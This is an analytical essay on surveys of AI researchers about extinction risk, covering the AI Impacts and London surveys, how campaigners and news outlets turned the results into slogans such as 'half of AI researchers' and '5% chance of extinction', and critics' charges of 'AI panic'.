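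Asking researchers to name their worries unprompted measures something different from asking them how likely extinction is. Someone who sees a 5% chance of catastrophe but is certain that AI will fill elections with fake videos may well name the fake videos. Someone who never thinks about extinction may write 5% when a questionnaire brings it up. The same people could produce both results, and AI Impacts' 2023 survey suggests that they might, since its respondents also worried most about false information. The London survey is good evidence that extinction is not foremost in most researchers' minds, but it doesn't measure how likely they think extinction is.

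The 3% also depends on how the team sorted the answers. Another 4.0% were about aligning or controlling AI, and 1.0% were about human disempowerment, which AI Impacts includes in its extinction questions. The team could put an answer in up to three categories, so these groups may overlap, but together they cover at most about 8% of answers. That is still a small share, though no single worry reached 11%.

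Non-response is a bigger problem for the London survey. O'Donovan and colleagues invited 99,516 people with papers on the preprint server arXiv, offered no payment and analyzed 4,260 replies. Grace contrasts their 4% response rate with her 15%, which is slightly unfair because she counts everyone who answered at least one question, while they left out incomplete surveys and people who had not given consent. If both teams count only people who finished, the AI Impacts rate is still much higher, at about 14% compared with 5%.

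O'Donovan and colleagues object that asking experts for probabilities sheds "very little light on diversity or uncertainty". This objection applies more to the headline median than to the full results. On the 2022 question about long-run impact, the median probability given to an extremely bad outcome was 5%, but 25% of respondents put it at zero and 48% put it at 10% or more. This spread is at least as informative as the median.

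Opinion may also have shifted since AI Impacts collected its latest published answers. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favored slowing or stopping frontier AI development. When AI Impacts asked about the pace of progress in 2023, 35% chose a slower pace. The questions are too different to measure a trend, but the answers give some reason to suspect that researchers are more worried now than the 2023 figures suggest.

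## Did the surveys become material for campaigns about AI doom?

In spring 2023, campaigners turned one result of the 2022 survey into the slogan that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of human extinction. The two figures are defensible as a description of the people who answered, but "extinction" is inaccurate because the question also covered outcomes that people would survive. Although the survey's wording made this mistake easy, the campaigners' use of the result does not make the survey itself advocacy.

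### From 162 answers to "half of AI researchers"

The slogan comes from the control version of the extinction question. Sundin's 2023 fact-check, *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*, reports that 81 of the 162 people who answered that question put the risk at 10% or more.

Harris and Raskin opened their talk, *The AI Dilemma*, with this figure. They asked whether the audience would board a plane if half its engineers saw a 10% chance of a crash. Soon afterwards they said they were "not here to talk about AGI apocalypse", meaning an AI that outsmarts people and carries out a badly phrased wish, although they called that a real concern. They went on to discuss deepfakes, voice scams and the race between companies. The figure got the audience's attention but had little to do with most of those dangers.

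Harris and Raskin had already shown their slides to heads of institutions and major media organizations, according to *The AI Dilemma* (2023), the Center for Humane Technology's page for the podcast version. The center, which they co-founded, released the podcast on March 24, 2023, and listed the slogan first among its "major takeaways". *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill* (2023), a New York Times essay they wrote with Yuval Noah Harari, the historian and author of *Sapiens*, came out the same day and opens with the airplane and the survey.

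Lester Holt also cited the survey when he interviewed Harris and Raskin for NBC Nightly News. A forum post reproduces the exchange under the title *AI ‘race to recklessness’ could have dire consequences*. A month after the essay, Max Tegmark (2023) used the figure twice in *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, replacing the airplane in the analogy with an asteroid that half of all astronomers feared. His Future of Life Institute had earlier given money to AI Impacts.

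All of them referred to a chance of at least 10%, but they described it differently:

| Version | Whose view | Cause | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey question (control version) | half of 162 respondents | "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" |
| Harris and Raskin, talk | "50% of AI researchers" | "our inability to control AI" | "humans go extinct" |
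| Harari and colleagues, New York Times | half of "over 700 top academics and researchers" | "future A.I. systems" | extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" |
| Holt, NBC | "nearly half" of AI researchers in a survey | AI | "an extremely bad outcome like human extinction" |
| Tegmark, Time | "half of AI researchers" | AI | "human extinction" |

Harris and Raskin can't have overlooked the words about disempowerment, because they kept them in the essay.

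The essay also implied that more than 700 people had answered the question, when 162 had. It described the respondents as the people "behind the leading artificial intelligence companies", although AI Impacts had chosen them for publishing at two conferences. And it applied the 10% figure to "future A.I. systems" in general, which is close to the wording of the general version of the question, where the median was 5%.

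Both the essay and Tegmark's article linked to the AI Impacts results, so anyone could have checked the figure. Other outlets repeated it anyway. Stuff's *Hold your AI horses, experts warn* (2023), a South African column, quoted the essay's sentence after saying that when Harari writes, "it is as if the world's conscience is speaking". Business Today's *MIT professor compares AI to a large asteroid moving toward Earth* (2023) repeated Tegmark's version the next day. This supports Weiss-Blatt's complaint that the media did not ask where the number came from. She called for corrections in April 2023, but the claim still appears twice on Time's page, which was last modified in August 2026.

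Sundin accuses the campaigners of picking the question with the higher risk, and he shows how easily someone could pick an optimistic result instead. On the long-run impact question, 110 of 559 respondents gave an extremely good outcome at least a 50% chance, while 50 gave an extremely bad outcome at least that chance. He jokes that the headline might as well be "50 percent chance that AI leads to paradise". His joke distorts the data more than the slogan does, since only 20% of respondents put the chance of an extremely good outcome that high, but his point about selection is fair.

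But the choice of question matters less than Sundin suggests. On that same question, 48% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance, which closely matches Holt's "nearly half". From the start, campaigners could more accurately have said that about half of the researchers who answered saw at least a 10% chance of extinction or something comparably bad. In the 2023 survey, 47% of those who got the general version of the extinction question also gave at least 10%.

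That defense has limits. The long-run impact question mentions extinction only as an example, and the share of respondents who gave 10% or more had fallen from 48% to 38% by 2023, well short of "nearly half". Sundin's title goes too far in the other direction. With a low response rate, nobody knows what share of all AI researchers would give 10% or more, so the title can't claim that it is below half.

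Sundin makes a better point about the airplane. Engineers who warn about a plane have built and inspected it, whereas the survey respondents were guessing about machines that nobody knew how to build. He compares this to asking the Wright brothers about the safety of a jumbo jet.

### The 5% headlines

Harris and Tegmark presented their figure as researchers' opinion, but in January 2024 many headlines about the 2023 survey presented the median guess of 5% as the risk itself, though nobody had calculated such a risk. *Media*, a list of coverage on Grace's website, includes nine pieces on that survey. Five have headlines that give 5% as the chance of extinction, including Nature Briefing's "There's a 5% risk that AI will wipe out humanity".

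Reporters differed on whether 5% was alarming. Business Insider's headline called it "only" 5%. IT Brew's *What’s so scary about AI besides human extinction* (2024) began with "Phew" and then asked whether 5% was good or bad. It also called the figure an "average estimate", but the mean for the general version was 16.2%. Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There’s a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* gave 5% as the chance that AI will "become uncontrollable and wipe out humanity". That wording is closest to the control version, whose median was 10%.

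These mistakes made the survey look less alarming than it was. Reporters could have used the 38% to 51% range in the paper's abstract to revive the "half of AI researchers" slogan, but most of the headlines on Grace's list used the median or did not mention extinction. Vox's headline said experts were "torn", and TIME's said the date when AI might outsmart people "depends who you ask". The coverage was careless, but reporters do not seem to have always chosen the most frightening figure.

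### Weiss-Blatt's account of the panic

Weiss-Blatt explains the spread of such claims mainly by who profits from them. She describes two ways to profit in *The AI Doomers’ Playbook*, published in Techdirt in April 2023. One is "AI panic marketing". Her example is OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, whose warnings also advertise the power of his products. She compares this to the alarm over disinformation on Facebook, which suggested to advertisers that the site could persuade anyone of anything. The other is "AI panic as a business", which means selling the alarm itself. She names Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky, and blames prestigious outlets for giving such people a platform.

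The article attacks the New York Times essay but does not mention the survey in its opening lines. Weiss-Blatt discussed the survey a week later in her thread. When she announced her longer article on the talk, Weiss-Blatt (2023) listed "freaking people out with dubious survey stats" as one of the campaign's methods in *The AI Dilemma’s Panic-as-a-Business*. She returned to the subject in *Follow the Funding of AI Doom*, an interview on the podcast AI Inside. The episode notes list criticism of the AI Impacts survey alongside funding and the use of fear to justify regulation.

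Two of Weiss-Blatt's more recent articles are about the wider campaign and don't discuss the surveys. In her 2024 recap for Techdirt, she described a recurring pattern in which "doomers" frighten people, the fear builds support for strict rules, and those who listened regret it. In December 2025, after a lockdown of OpenAI's San Francisco offices over alleged threats by a cofounder of the protest group Stop AI, she argued that talk of imminent doom can radicalize vulnerable people.

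In her April 2026 review of the documentary *The AI Doc*, Weiss-Blatt accuses the filmmakers of false balance, or treating unequal positions as equally credible. The three claims she sets out to debunk are about an experiment on AI blackmail, the regulation of AI and the water that data centers use, not the survey. The survey is connected to the film only indirectly. In a footnote, she notes that the producers decided to make a film about AI after watching *The AI Dilemma*.

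Weiss-Blatt's account of how the "half of AI researchers" figure spread is quite accurate. Her explanation of the campaigners' motives is harder to test, because someone who sincerely believed that AI had a 10% chance of ending humanity would also give talks, write for newspapers and raise money.

The same argument returned in September 2026, after Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, many people saw the statement as a blunder or as "fear marketing" ahead of the company's stock market listing. Axios noted that influential figures in AI had said similar things for years, citing estimates from Geoffrey Hinton (10–20%) and Elon Musk (up to 20%) but no survey.

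Campaigners evidently no longer need AI Impacts to make their case, since they can cite a few famous people's estimates instead. Those estimates represent the field less well than a survey with a 15% response rate, which at least includes researchers who put the risk at zero.

### Is the survey itself advocacy?

A survey is advocacy if its authors design or report it to reach a conclusion they have already chosen. Grace clearly has a reason to care about the answer, but that alone does not make a survey advocacy. In the AI Impacts FAQ, she writes that the survey disproves a common assumption that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, and that it "makes a case for serious investigation of the concern". She also argues that every policy on AI is implicitly a bet on the future, so it is better to hear many informed guesses than to rely on the unstated guesses of whoever is in charge.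 She recommends "urgent more dedicated analysis" over acting on the exact numbers. In Scientific American, she said the concerns add up to "an emphasis to be careful about these things".

Some people who want more attention to AI risk value the survey for similar reasons. One forum commenter said it might be "the most legible short argument to start paying attention we have".

However, Grace also says that if no AI researchers were worried, the public would have a strong reason to feel reassured. Her survey could have produced that result and embarrassed her, which makes it a poor tool for propaganda. Even on forums where many people share Tegmark's worries, some readers wanted the figure reported properly. The forum commenter was also correcting another user's garbled summary and asking people to be careful with the details. Another commenter objected that Tegmark's claim was misleading,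 because the survey had found it true only of the people who responded.

The papers are not written like campaign material either, since they also report the respondents' optimism, their disagreements and the unreliability of their forecasts. Grace herself has warned against the shorthand "risk of extinction".

She could have done more to discourage it. The warning dates from October 2025, two and a half years after the slogan spread, and it does not mention the slogan or the people who used it. Her media page lists the New York Times essay and the 5% headlines without comment. The best remedy would be to ask about extinction and disempowerment separately. Campaigners would then have a figure for extinction alone, which would probably be lower.

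Nobody seems to have answered Weiss-Blatt by name about the surveys. Grace's FAQ answers several of her objections and attributes most criticism to "basic misunderstandings", but it never mentions her. Matthew Adelstein's reply, noted earlier, did name her but was about money. Stop AI named her only to swear at her, in a post that she quotes. The replies to her objections defend the survey but not the slogan. Harris, Raskin and Tegmark do not appear to have responded to her criticism of how they used the figure.
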